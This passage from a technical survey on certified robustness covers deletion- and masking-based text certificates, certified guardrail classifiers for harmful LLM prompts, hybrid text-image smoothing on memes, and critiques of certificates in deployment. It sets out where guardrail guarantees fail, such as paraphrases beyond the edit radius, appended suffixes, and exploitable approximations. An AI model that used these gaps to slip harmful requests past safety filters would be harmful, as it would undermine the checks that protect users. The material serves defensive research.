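Deletion protects against insertions and replacements too, because two texts of different lengths can become identical once enough words are gone. Suppose the defender deletes each word with probability p. If the attacker inserted k words, all of them disappear with probability p^k, and what remains has the same distribution as if the attacker had done nothing. Similar reasoning gives a lower limit on the probability of A for each kind of edit:

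- k insertions: p^k · pA
- k deletions: 1 − (1 − pA)/p^k
- k replacements: pA − (1 − p^k)

With p = 0.9, pA = 0.95 and two edits, the limits are 0.77, 0.94 and 0.76. Replacements weaken the guarantee most because each one removes an original word and adds a new one.

A single deletion rate suits some lengths better than others. A rate that leaves enough of a short review to judge its tone keeps far more of a long article than a classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the rate with the length n of the text:

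rate = max(p_min, 1 − m/n).

Here p_min is the minimum deletion rate and m is roughly the number of words that remain from a text of average length. If p_min is 0.9 and the average text has 200 words, m is 20. A 1,000-word text then has a deletion rate of 0.98 and also keeps about 20 words. If pA is 0.95 at both rates, the longer text's certified radius under a majority vote is 29 replacements at 0.98 and 5 at the fixed rate of 0.9.

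AdaptDel's proof, unlike the usual smoothing proof, allows for an attacker who influences the noise level, which here is the deletion rate. The attacker can change this rate only by changing the length of the text. For each radius r, the procedure calculates the new length and rate for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r. It then solves a knapsack problem whose items are the possible shortened texts, grouped by the number of words they keep. It certifies r only if the predicted class still scores highest in every combination. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into length ranges and uses training data to find the best number of words to keep in each.

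Huang and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on two datasets of reviews, one of spam and one of unreliable news. The mean certified radius was over 50% larger on average than for CERT-ED and RanMASK, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2%. The gains were greatest for long texts. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size can correspond to only about five additional edits, because each additional replacement in a 500-word text multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

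### Refilling the gaps

Masked sentences are hard to classify, much as noisy photographs are, and denoising helps here too. SelfDenoise (2024) asks a language model to fill in the hidden words before classification. This takes a lot of computation, and nothing checks whether the new words fit. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, propose a faster procedure:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of them.
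2. The system masks some of these words at random and fills the gaps with synonyms, mostly from the lexical database WordNet.
3. It groups the resulting texts by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. The classifier labels the remaining texts, and the system computes a radius from the votes.

The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier and 1,000 altered copies per input. SST-2 consists of short film reviews, AG News of news articles, and GSM8K of math word problems.

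| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. In a separate test with the open model Vicuna on SST-2, the TextBugger attack succeeded 41.3% of the time against CluCERT, compared with 52.3% against RanMASK.

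These radii depend on an approximation that an attacker can exploit. The proof multiplies the probability that a changed word stays visible by a factor γ, an upper bound on how often seeing such a word changes the prediction. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary masking bound. Wang and colleagues instead set γ to roughly the probability of the predicted class, assuming that the prediction is independent of whether the changed words are visible. This assumption is false for the words that most affect the prediction, which are the ones an attacker will choose.

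Suppose the system keeps three words out of ten, so each word stays visible with probability 0.3. The classifier returns A whenever it sees one key word, and often enough otherwise that pA is 0.75. The approximation allows for a fall of 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.225. This leaves 0.525, so the system certifies the prediction against one changed word. If the attacker replaces the key word with one that always produces the wrong answer, the probability of A falls by the full 0.3, to 0.45, and the prediction changes.

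The proof also requires the refilled texts to be identical whenever all the changed words are hidden. Replacing a hidden word with one of its synonyms doesn't ensure this, because the attacker's word may have different synonyms. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, and one change to the original could lead the language model to keep different words. CluCERT's radii are therefore better treated as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

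### Low thresholds in safety classifiers

A safety classifier, or guardrail, checks whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. Chen and colleagues smooth such a classifier by altering the prompt at random, repairing it with a second model, and asking a language model whether the result is safe. The smoothed score is the probability that the language model answers "unsafe". The system flags the prompt if the score is at least a threshold τ.

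A majority vote would set τ to 0.5, but certificates for short harmful requests then fail. Such a request may depend on two or three words, which heavy masking would hide, so Chen and colleagues mask each word with a probability of only 0.1. Even if the classifier flags every masked copy of the original, the guaranteed score after k changes is 0.1^k, which is 0.1 after one change and 0.01 after two, both below 0.5.

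The defender can still get a certificate by lowering τ. The guarantee covers only attacks that try to make a harmful prompt pass as safe, so the certificate only has to show that the prompt's score stays above τ, however low τ is. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.000046. The table shows the average certified radius at different thresholds for 50 harmful requests and three classifiers, at an average estimated pA of about 0.95.

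| Threshold τ | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best classifier in their main comparison, based on GPT-4o, had an average radius of 2.02 with random replacement.

The low threshold makes false alarms much more likely. The system flags a harmless prompt if the classifier calls as few as one in 22,000 of its noisy copies unsafe. A classifier that wrongly flagged one noisy copy in 1,000 would seem very accurate, yet the smoothed system would block every such prompt. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by instructing the classifier to answer "safe" whenever a request was unclear. They then tested it on 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of ordinary prompts, and it flagged none. For a single prompt, this result puts the flagging rate below 0.000046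 with 99% confidence, and they used this bound to set τ. They caution that they chose the threshold using the same prompts, so the test does not establish a false-alarm rate for other harmless prompts.

The certificate also protects in only one direction. It does not guarantee that a harmless prompt stays unflagged after a single typing error, because with a masking rate of 0.1, one changed word could in the worst case raise the prompt's score from 0 to 0.9.

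A low threshold also requires a deployed system to do a lot of computation. If an attacker lowers a harmful prompt's score to 0.000046, a system that checks 1,000 noisy copies has about a 4.5% chance of flagging at least one. To raise that chance to 99%, it has to check about 100,000 copies of every prompt it receives. To compute the certificates, Chen and colleagues used a million copies per harmful request, and the full set of tests took about two weeks on eight graphics cards.

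### Do certified edits preserve meaning?

Critics object that the perturbation sets for text don't match the changes that preserve meaning, and the evidence against synonym lists is strong. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that a large share of the replacement words from four widely used substitution methods were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. One reason is that methods using WordNet ignore which sense of a word the sentence requires. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), human raters generally disagreed that the new word preserved the meaning.

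*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that people asked about similarity may call two long texts similar merely because they share most of their words. It recommends asking directly whether the change preserves the meaning and requiring an average score of at least 4 out of 5.

For a classifier, a substitution only has to preserve the correct label, not the whole meaning. *Double Perturbation* (2021) asked annotators to label the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym substitution. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original examples and 71% of the examples constructed to be vulnerable. This supports using synonym sets as a rough approximation for sentiment. But for the other 29% of vulnerable examples, a certificate covering the substitution would guarantee the same prediction for two sentences that people label differently.

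Defenders can also reply that a certificate is still true when the synonym list contains too many words, because a prediction that is constant over the whole list is also constant over the good synonyms in it. This is a fair reply for long documents, where a few odd words rarely change the topic. It is weaker for short texts, where a larger certified radius is more likely to include a text with a different correct label.

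Chen and colleagues estimated this limit. Let K be the smallest number of words whose information must be removed to make a request harmless. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, K is 2. A classifier that is right about every altered text can't have a radius above K − 1. In their annotations of the 50 harmful requests, K − 1 averaged 2.12, so the GPT-4o classifier's radius of 2.02 is close to the maximum. When they used GPT-4o to repair the masked text for a classifier based on Llama-3-8B, the average radius rose to 2.76. If the annotations are right, that classifier is certain to flag some texts that are no longer harmful.

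Appended text has the same problem. In their suffix test, the attacker may replace words after the prompt's first ten tokens, including added padding. The Llama-3-8B classifier had an average radius of 6.57 at a masking rate of 0.25. At a rate of 1, the radius is infinite because the classifier ignores everything after those ten tokens. But adding "Do not answer this" to a harmful request can reasonably make it harmless, so a correct classifier should sometimes change its answer.

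A limit on edit distance also excludes many changes that preserve meaning. A paraphrase may differ from the original in every word, which puts it far beyond any certified radius. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning. Chen and colleagues don't cover insertions, deletions or long hand-written prompts.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) check a region of the network's internal vectors instead of counting edits. Knowledge continuity also uses internal vectors, but it relies on an average over data, while this method covers every point in the region. The researchers draw a box around the final hidden vectors of 10,000 known harmful prompts and check whether the classifier would flag every point in it. The last layer computes a weighted sum, so the lowest possible score is easy to find by setting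 each coordinate to whichever end of its range lowers the sum. If this score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

None of the boxes Kezins and colleagues tested passed, whether they used one large box or several small ones, for classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. These failures don't show that a harmful prompt can evade the classifiers, because the worst corner of a box combines the most harmless-looking value of every coordinate, and there may be no prompt that produces such a vector. The researchers could not recover one. A passing box would not have shown that a classifier catches all harmful prompts either, since the single box for Llama contained only 23% of the harmful prompts held out for testing. They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the harmful vectors and estimated how much of each distribution the classifier flags. At the threshold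 that best balanced missed prompts and false alarms, the estimates were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe harmful prompts like those already collected, but an attacker can write one whose vector lies elsewhere.

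## Whether guarantees carry over to combined text and images

Text and an image can each be harmless alone but harmful in combination. Delattre and colleagues give the example of a meme with the words "Look how many people love you" printed on a photograph of an empty desert, which turns the friendly words into an insult. The meme comes from Hateful Memes, a dataset for testing whether classifiers can interpret text and image together.

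Separate certificates for a text and an image guarantee nothing about the two combined. A text classifier may provably label the words safe under any three edits, and an image classifier may provably label the photograph safe under any small change. Both certificates can hold even if the words and photograph together are an insult, so a useful certificate has to cover the classification of the pair.

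### Why two certificates do not make one

A defender could certify the joint decision separately for changes to the text with the image fixed and for changes to the image with the text fixed. Even together, these two certificates don't cover an attacker who changes both at once, because each holds only while one input stays fixed.

Delattre and colleagues show this with a text whose noisy copies take only two forms, a and b, and an image with Gaussian noise. In randomised smoothing, the worst-case classifier returns the predicted class A wherever the likelihood ratio is at most some threshold t. The noise on the text is independent of the noise on the image, so the joint ratio is a product:

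γ(text, image) = γ₁(text) · γ₂(image).

In their example, text a has a ratio of 1 and text b has a much larger one. This is impossible because the ratios must average to 1 under the original text, but the argument only needs the two ratios to differ. Suppose text a has probability 2/3 around the original text and 1/3 around the altered text, and text b has the reverse, which gives ratios of 0.5 and 2. The worst-case classifier then returns A on copies with text a if the image ratio is at most 2t, and on copies with text b only if it is at most t/2. The image cut-off therefore depends on the text. Two separate certificates would use one fixed cut-off for each input, and no such pair describes this classifier.

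### Hybrid smoothing

The hybrid certificate of Delattre and colleagues directly solves the joint problem of certifying text and images together. The attacker may change up to d tokens and move the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to r.

1. Run many noisy copies of the pair through the classifier, with independent noise on the text and the image, and compute a lower bound pA on the probability of A.
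2. For one possible altered text, work out the likelihood ratio γ₁ of each noisy text.
3. Find the threshold t at which the worst-case classifier returns A with probability exactly pA around the original pair:
   Σ P(noisy text | original) · Φ(r/2σ + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ₁)) = pA.
4. With the same t, compute the probability of A around the altered pair:
   V = Σ P(noisy text | altered) · Φ(r/2σ + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ₁) − r/σ).
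5. Repeat this for every permitted text change and certify the pair if the lowest V is above the decision threshold.

For each noisy text, the Φ term in step 3 is the share of noisy images whose ratio is low enough for the classifier to return A. The sum increases with t, so a computer can find t by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval until it is narrow enough. V never increases as r grows, so checking the largest permitted image change is enough.

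Step 5 can be computed without going through every possible text if the noise replaces each token with a random one at a fixed rate. V then depends only on how many tokens the attacker changed, and the noisy texts fall into a few groups, whose number grows with d². Rounding cannot make the radius too large, because the procedure always keeps the end of the interval that gives the smaller radius.

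### A case with two text outcomes

For the two texts above, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and an attacker who moves the image by 0.25, bisection gives t = 2.3. The worst-case classifier then returns A for 99.95% of the noisy images that come with text a and 70.1% of those that come with text b. The total around the original pair is 2/3 × 0.9995 + 1/3 × 0.701 = 0.9, which equals pA as required. Around the altered pair, the two shares fall to 99.7% and 51.1%, and the text probabilities swap, so V is 1/3 × 0.997 + 2/3 × 0.511 = 0.673.

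| Change | Lowest probability of A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Text only | 0.80 |
| Image only, by 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Text, and image by 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Image only, by 0.6 | 0.53 |
| Text, and image by 0.6 | 0.46 |

Under a majority vote, one certificate covers the text change alone, and another covers image changes of up to 0.64 alone. If the attacker changes both, the image radius falls to 0.54. Subtracting the two separate losses would also be unsafe, because at an image change of 0.25 it gives 0.683, slightly above the true minimum of 0.673.

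The same case shows why Gaussian noise on the image makes the text problem easier. With text alone, the worst-case classifier has to return A on every copy with text a and on 70% of the copies with text b, even though the copies with text b are identical. This is the fractional knapsack from the previous section. With an image attached, each copy with text b has a different noisy image, so the image ratio breaks the ties and a single threshold can match any value of pA exactly. As the image noise grows relative to the image change, the result approaches the text-only answer of 0.80.

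### Tests on memes

Delattre and colleagues tested the certificate on LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that labels a text and image as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. They started with the Hateful Memes dataset and removed texts that the model already classified as unsafe. They then used an editing model to erase the writing from the images and kept the 400 pairs in which the text and image were each safe alone but unsafe together.

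In the main test, the attacker may append tokens to the text and slightly change the whole image. The noise replaces each token in the appended region with probability 0.25 and leaves the original prompt unchanged. A denoiser cleans the noisy images before classification. The system flags a text-image pair if at least 0.0046% of its noisy copies are classified as unsafe, the threshold Chen and colleagues used for text.

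The table gives averages over 100 pairs that at least one method certified, so it leaves out pairs that no method certified.

| Method | Image radius (ℓ2) | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only smoothing | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text-only smoothing | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid smoothing | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The hybrid radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker appends one token. In a test with σ = 1, the image radius averaged 3.21 at each pair's largest certified text budget. Protecting against joint attacks therefore weakens either single-input guarantee only slightly in this setting.

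These image radii are much larger than those for ImageNet in earlier sections, mainly because the threshold is low. With σ = 1, a pair that the model flags in only half of its noisy copies has an image-only radius of 3.9 at this threshold and zero under a majority vote. An attack designed for the smoothed classifier raised the probability of "safe" to about 74% within the certified budgets. That would win a majority vote, but evading this system requires 99.995%. However, Chen and colleagues derived the threshold from a text classifier's behaviour on ordinary prompts, so it does not limit false alarms for harmless memes.

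Certified accuracy falls quickly as the number of appended tokens grows. With up to three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, it was 38% at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1. With five or more tokens, it was close to zero even when the image stayed fixed. No input can be certified against eight appended tokens at this noise rate, because the noise replaces all eight with probability 0.25⁸, or 0.0015%, which is below the threshold.

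More text noise raises the average certified text budget but reduces the share of pairs that can be certified. At a replacement rate of 0.1, Delattre and colleagues certified 82% of pairs, with an average text budget of 2.3 tokens. At a rate of 0.5, they certified 59%, with an average of 4.0 tokens. At a rate of 1, the noise erases everything the attacker appended, so all the certified pairs (41% of the total) reached the largest budget tested, eight tokens.

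This design requires the system to identify where the original prompt ends. If the attacker can change any token rather than only append new ones, the noise has to cover the whole text, and the guarantee nearly disappears. The average text budget was 0.33 tokens for the hybrid certificate and 1.02 for text alone. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 34% with noise on the whole text and 94% with noise on only the appended tokens.

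Part of this weakness is unavoidable. Delattre and colleagues point out that replacing "love" with "hate" in the desert meme can change the model's answer to "safe". The answer arguably should change, since an empty desert then suggests that nobody hates the reader, so a correct classifier can't have a certificate against that edit.

Inputs that are harmful only in combination are also uncommon in a broader benchmark, making up 7.5% of the 1,680 samples in MM-SafetyBench, a safety test for vision-language models. On those inputs, the average text budget was 3.62 tokens and the average image radius was 3.37, so the results were not limited to the memes. The low share limits how often ordinary traffic needs this kind of certificate, but an attacker can choose to submit only such pairs.

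The method also applies to data other than images. On census records that mix numbers with categories, a hybrid certificate for an income classifier covered over 30% of records at a numerical radius of 1.9 when the categories stayed fixed. With two categories changed, it covered no records beyond a radius of 0.75.

Running the vision-language model takes most of the computation. With 10,000 noisy copies per pair, the full set of hybrid certificates took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics card, of which solving for the threshold took less than one second. The image-only certificate took 156 seconds. A faster version of the hybrid method took 44 seconds but reduced the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the text budget from 1.48 to 1.23. Enforcing the low threshold in deployment requires about 100,000 copies, as it does for text, which would take more than seven minutes per pair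 even at the faster speed.

### Subsampling both inputs

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, avoids mixing two kinds of noise by treating every input as a list of elements, such as pixels, video frames or audio frames. It keeps a random selection of elements from each input, discards the rest, and takes a majority vote over many selections. The attacker may change any r₁ elements of the first input and r₂ of the second, by any amount.

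The proof resembles the one for hiding words. Let s be the probability that a selection contains none of the changed elements. If the method keeps kᵢ of the nᵢ elements of input i, then

s = Πᵢ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. The attack can lower the probability of A by at most 1 − s and raise a rival's by at most 1 − s. If the rival has all the remaining probability, A wins as long as pA is above 1.5 − s, apart from a tiny rounding term.

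One test used emotion recognition from video clips with sound, and kept 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If eight video frames and eight audio frames are changed, s is 0.675 × 0.904 = 0.61, so pA has to be about 0.89. MMCert correctly certified more than 40% of clips with these changes. Randomized ablation, an older method that pools all the elements before selecting from them, certified none.

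Randomized ablation pools the video and audio frames and samples both at the same rate, although one changed video frame is a far larger share of the video than one changed audio frame is of the sound. MMCert, by Wang and colleagues, samples each input separately, so it can keep fewer elements of whichever is easier to attack. Their comparison exaggerates this advantage because they used only 100 random selections per clip. Even if the network predicts the same class for all 100, the lower bound on pA, the probability of that class on a random selection, is at most 0.93 at their confidence level. Randomized ablation needs about 0.96, so it could not have certified any clip, however good the network was. With ten changed frames per input, 100 selections are also too few for MMCert, which certified nothing. It still certified more than 40% of clips when the attacker could only add ten frames,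 and more than 60% when the attacker could only delete ten.

Subsampling suits inputs that repeat the same evidence, such as a video of a face that shows one emotion in many frames. A meme's label may depend on one word and one object, which subsampling can remove. When Delattre and colleagues applied independent subsampling to their memes and kept half of each input, the average probability of "unsafe" fell to 12%, and they could not certify any of 100 pairs. They also got no certificates when they kept the whole image and a fifth of the text, or the whole text and a fifth of the image.

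The average probability of 12% is far above the 0.0046% threshold in the main tests, so the standard for subsampling must have been stricter here. But even with the lower threshold, the guarantee would fail for the average pair. If half of the tokens remain, one changed token is visible in half of the selections, so in the worst case an attacker could lower the probability by up to 50 percentage points, more than the 12% available. Keeping fewer elements doesn't help. At 5%, a changed token is visible in 5% of selections, while the average probability of "unsafe" is 1.8%.

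Delattre and colleagues attribute the difference to additive noise, which preserves the connection between text and image. Their threat model also helps, because the hybrid method's noise leaves the original prompt untouched, while subsampling removes parts of it. However, the two methods protect against different attacks. MMCert covers attacks that completely change a few pixels, such as a sticker, and hybrid smoothing covers faint changes to every pixel.

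### Margin radii for separate encoders

Margin certificates also extend to several inputs if the model processes each one separately and merges the results at the end. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analyse models in which each input has its own encoder and a linear classifier reads the combined features. The lead of the correct class over a rival is then a sum,

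lead = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + b,

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the margins that the two inputs contribute, c₁ and c₂ are the classifier's weights on them, and b is a constant. If ζ₁ and ζ₂ have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, the lead stays positive for every joint perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

lead / √((c₁L₁)² + (c₂L₂)²).

For example, suppose the lead is 1, c₁L₁ is 4 for sound and c₂L₂ is 3 for video. The radius is 0.25 if the attacker changes only the sound, 0.33 if only the video, and 0.20 if both. An attacker who used both single-input radii at once could reduce the lead by 2, twice its size. Certifying a prediction requires calculating the radius for every rival class and using the smallest.

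The formula also explains why attacks on one input often work better than attacks on the other. A model that relies heavily on sound gives it a large weight c₁, and if the sound encoder is also sensitive, c₁L₁ dominates the denominator. On Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of action videos with sound, Yang and colleagues found attacks on the audio more effective than attacks on the picture, both under ordinary training and under three robust training methods. They propose a training method that first enlarges the margin of the input the model relies on less, then adjusts the weights.

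*Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of radius for late fusion, in which each type of input has its own classifier and the model takes a weighted average of their scores. The derivation keeps the weights fixed during the attack. Some of the tested systems choose weights for each input, and an attacker could influence that choice, so the radius doesn't apply to them as it stands. The paper's tests measure accuracy under random noise, not certified radii.

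*SAGG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average radii on Kinetics-Sounds of 0.185 for its training method and 0.073 for a simple baseline. It estimates the Lipschitz constants from the encoders' slopes on validation data. The encoders may be steeper elsewhere, so these estimates are not upper limits and the radii are not certificates.

Models of this kind also can't correctly classify all the memes that make joint certificates necessary. Replacing "love" with "hate" removes the insult from the desert meme, and so does replacing the desert with a crowd. Making both replacements restores the insult, because the meme now says "Look how many people hate you" over a crowd. The two insulting memes contain the same two texts and two images as the two harmless ones. If a model adds a text score to an image score, the insulting memes' scores therefore sum to the same total as the harmless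 memes' scores, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

Current vision-language models can represent such interactions because they combine text and image through attention, but standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that certification is most natural for single components such as image encoders, and calls end-to-end certification of merging, text generation and instruction-following still challenging. Hybrid smoothing avoids analyzing the merging step by treating the whole model as a black box, but it certifies only a yes-or-no decision.

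### Certifying a change described in words

Text can also describe the perturbation. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies image classifications against changes such as "more triangular" or "on a plate", which no pixel distance captures well. The method uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors of length 1, called embeddings, in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the prompt, such as "a photo of a gyoza", whose embedding is closest to the image's.

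To describe a change, the user writes two prompts that differ only in one attribute, for example "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. The method splits the image's embedding into a part in this plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the first part towards the target and keeps the remainder fixed:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

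where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. The angle φ measures how far the change has gone. Either the second prompt or a reference image sets its end point.

The margin between two classes along this path has a simple form,

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C depend on the image and the prompts. The prediction can change only where some margin is zero, so the method solves this equation for every pair of classes and sorts the solutions. Between neighbouring solutions the prediction is constant. For example, if m(φ) = 0.03 cos φ − 0.04 sin φ + 0.01, the margin starts at 0.04 and reaches zero at about 48 degrees. For one photograph of gyoza, the prediction stayed the same for the first 77% of the path towards "triangular" and then changed to samosa, a triangular pastry. On the path towards "on a plate" it never changed.

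This partition is exact for the path, but a real photograph of a triangular gyoza may have an embedding some distance away from it. Yang and colleagues allow for a mismatch of up to δ between image and text embeddings. A prediction of class c is then stable at φ if, for every rival c′,

m(φ) > δ · ‖u_c − u_c′‖,

where u_c and u_c′ are the embeddings of the two class prompts. In the example, if these embeddings are 0.5 apart and δ is 0.02, the margin must exceed 0.01, and the certified range shrinks from 48 to 37 degrees. At δ = 0.08 nothing is left.

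The margin cannot exceed the distance between the two class embeddings, so no certificate holds once δ reaches 1. Two unit vectors are less than 1 apart only if their cosine similarity is above 0.5. A bound that covers every matching image and text is therefore useful only if every such pair is that similar, and vision-language models are known to have a gap between image and text embeddings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap makes the bound conservative. They tested chosen values of δ and left measuring the real mismatch to future work.

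They compared their paths with sequences of images that showed the change gradually. For each path, they calculated the share on which the classifier's prediction stayed the same, then measured the difference between that share and the share for a path fitted to the images. The baseline, ExactLine, blends two images pixel by pixel. For changes of colour in photographs of cars, the average difference was 11.3 percentage points with a text prompt as the target, 6.2 with a reference image and 32.8 for ExactLine. For changes of viewpoint in photographs of aircraft, it was 26.8 points with a text prompt, 27.4 with a reference image and 31.9 for ExactLine. Several other comparisons gave a difference of zero, but this can happen simply because the prediction never changes on the fitted path. The aircraft result suggests that a certificate can be exact for the path and still be a poor guide to how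 the classifier behaves when a camera moves.

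## Whether a certificate makes a deployed classifier secure

A certificate can be exact for the changes it covers and still leave a system open to attack. Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They object to the conclusions operators will draw from a certificate once the classifier runs on inputs from strangers, not to the proofs themselves.

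### The sceptics' case

A certificate can apply to an attacked image and its wrong label. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the network labels it "dog". If the altered image lies well inside the "dog" region, the procedure certifies it, and the radius describes how far the image is from the "cat" region. Most research papers avoid this problem because the person computing the certificate has the clean image and its correct label, but an operator has only the image that arrived.

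Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has altered the input. Attacked images might tend to have small certified radii, because many attacks stop just past the decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb for ranking inputs by risk, but no proof supports it, and an attacker who knows the rule can move the image further past the boundary. They consider only the absence of a certificate reliable enough to act on.

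They also warn that certificates can help attackers. A certified radius rules out every perturbation within it, so an attacker who sees the radius can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This precaution is sensible, but the objection is limited because the guarantee already holds against an attacker who knows the whole network and could compute the radius without help. Publishing the radius saves that attacker some work, but it does not create adversarial examples within the radius. Secrecy matters more against attackers who can only send queries.

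Finally, Cullen and colleagues warn of false confidence, since a company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protections. They consider the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, and answer that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. This is a prediction, and they give no measurements of such behaviour for certified classifiers. They point instead to research on how explaining differential privacy guarantees affects users' confidence in them.

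### What a certificate on a received input proves

Defenders use a prediction only if it is certified, and the system otherwise abstains, as Zargarbashi and colleagues explain. The reason, given in the first section, is that the network predicts the same class for the received input x′ and the original input x if the system certifies x′ at radius r and the attacker moved x by at most r.

Suppose that a prediction with a deterministic certificate is wrong, and that the attack did not change the true class. Then either the attacker moved the input by more than r, or the network was already wrong about the original.

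| Size of the change | Prediction for the original | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| At most r | Correct | The correct answer, or abstention |
| At most r | Wrong | The same wrong answer, or abstention |
| More than r | Either | Any answer, with or without a certificate |

An attack within the certified distance can't have changed a certified answer, so the operator doesn't need to know whether one took place. Cullen and colleagues concede this for attackers known to stay within that distance. Such attackers can still force the classifier to abstain, which may be harmful in itself if, for example, a small team of human reviewers has to handle every abstention.

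The procedure also makes a successful attack harder. Suppose the network gives the correct class everywhere within distance R of x. An attacker has to move the input by more than R to change the prediction, but the system refuses inputs just past the decision boundary because it can't certify them at radius r. To get a wrong prediction certified at x′, the attacker needs a whole ball of radius r around x′ with the wrong class. This ball can't overlap the ball of radius R around x, so the attacker has to move the input by more than R + r. If both radii are 0.5, the required distance doubles from 0.5 to 1.0.

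The operator can't measure the distance from the original input x to the altered input x′, because only x′ arrives, so the budget for how much the input can change is an assumption about the attacker. The usual justification is that people would notice larger changes, but an attacker can spread an ℓ2 change of 1.0 so thinly over a photograph that it is hard to see. In an automated system, a person may never look at the image.

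The argument also doesn't cover errors on unaltered inputs. The smoothed ResNet-50 in the first section got about one in five of its certified predictions wrong. An attacker who can choose the image can submit an unaltered one that the network misclassifies with a certificate.

### When the attacker uses a different distance

A budget also has to be stated in the right distance. Suppose a certificate covers ℓp changes of size r in an input with d values, and the attacker has a limit in the ℓq distance. Cullen and colleagues show that the guarantee carries over only up to an ℓq size of

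min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) · r.

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to r/√d, where d is the input dimension (the same conversion as in the section on smoothing). An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives the following ℓ∞ guarantees.

| Colour image | Number of values, d | √d | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius | In brightness steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.0090 | 2.3 |
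| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 0.0013 | 0.33 |

Both radii are well below the usual limit of 8 steps. Stored images change in whole steps, so a guarantee of a third of a step on the larger image does not cover even the smallest ℓ∞ attack, which can change every value by one step. The ℓ2 certificate still covers one-step changes if they affect no more than 16,256 values, or about 11% of the total.

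Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 also gives a weak guarantee. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the entire perturbation into a single input value.

These figures are lower bounds on the perturbation an attack needs. For a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w, the true ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius multiplied by ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. This factor is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and 1/√d if all the weights have the same size. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, it is about 1.25/√d, which would raise the CIFAR-10 figure from 2.3 steps to 2.9. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is therefore nearly exact for a linear classifier that uses all of its input values.

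Other changes are large in every standard distance but hardly noticeable. If a CIFAR-10 image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels, or 96 colour values, by the full brightness range. The ℓ2 distance is 9.8, almost twenty times a certified radius of 0.5. Cullen and colleagues list rotations and shifts among the attacks that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover. They suggest designing certificates for specific threats and combining several to cover more kinds of change, which adds computation for every input.

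### Rounding in the certificate

Even if the distance and budget are right, the running system may differ from the one in the proof. Most proofs use real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Murray points out that rounding matters both when calculating the certificate and when running the network.

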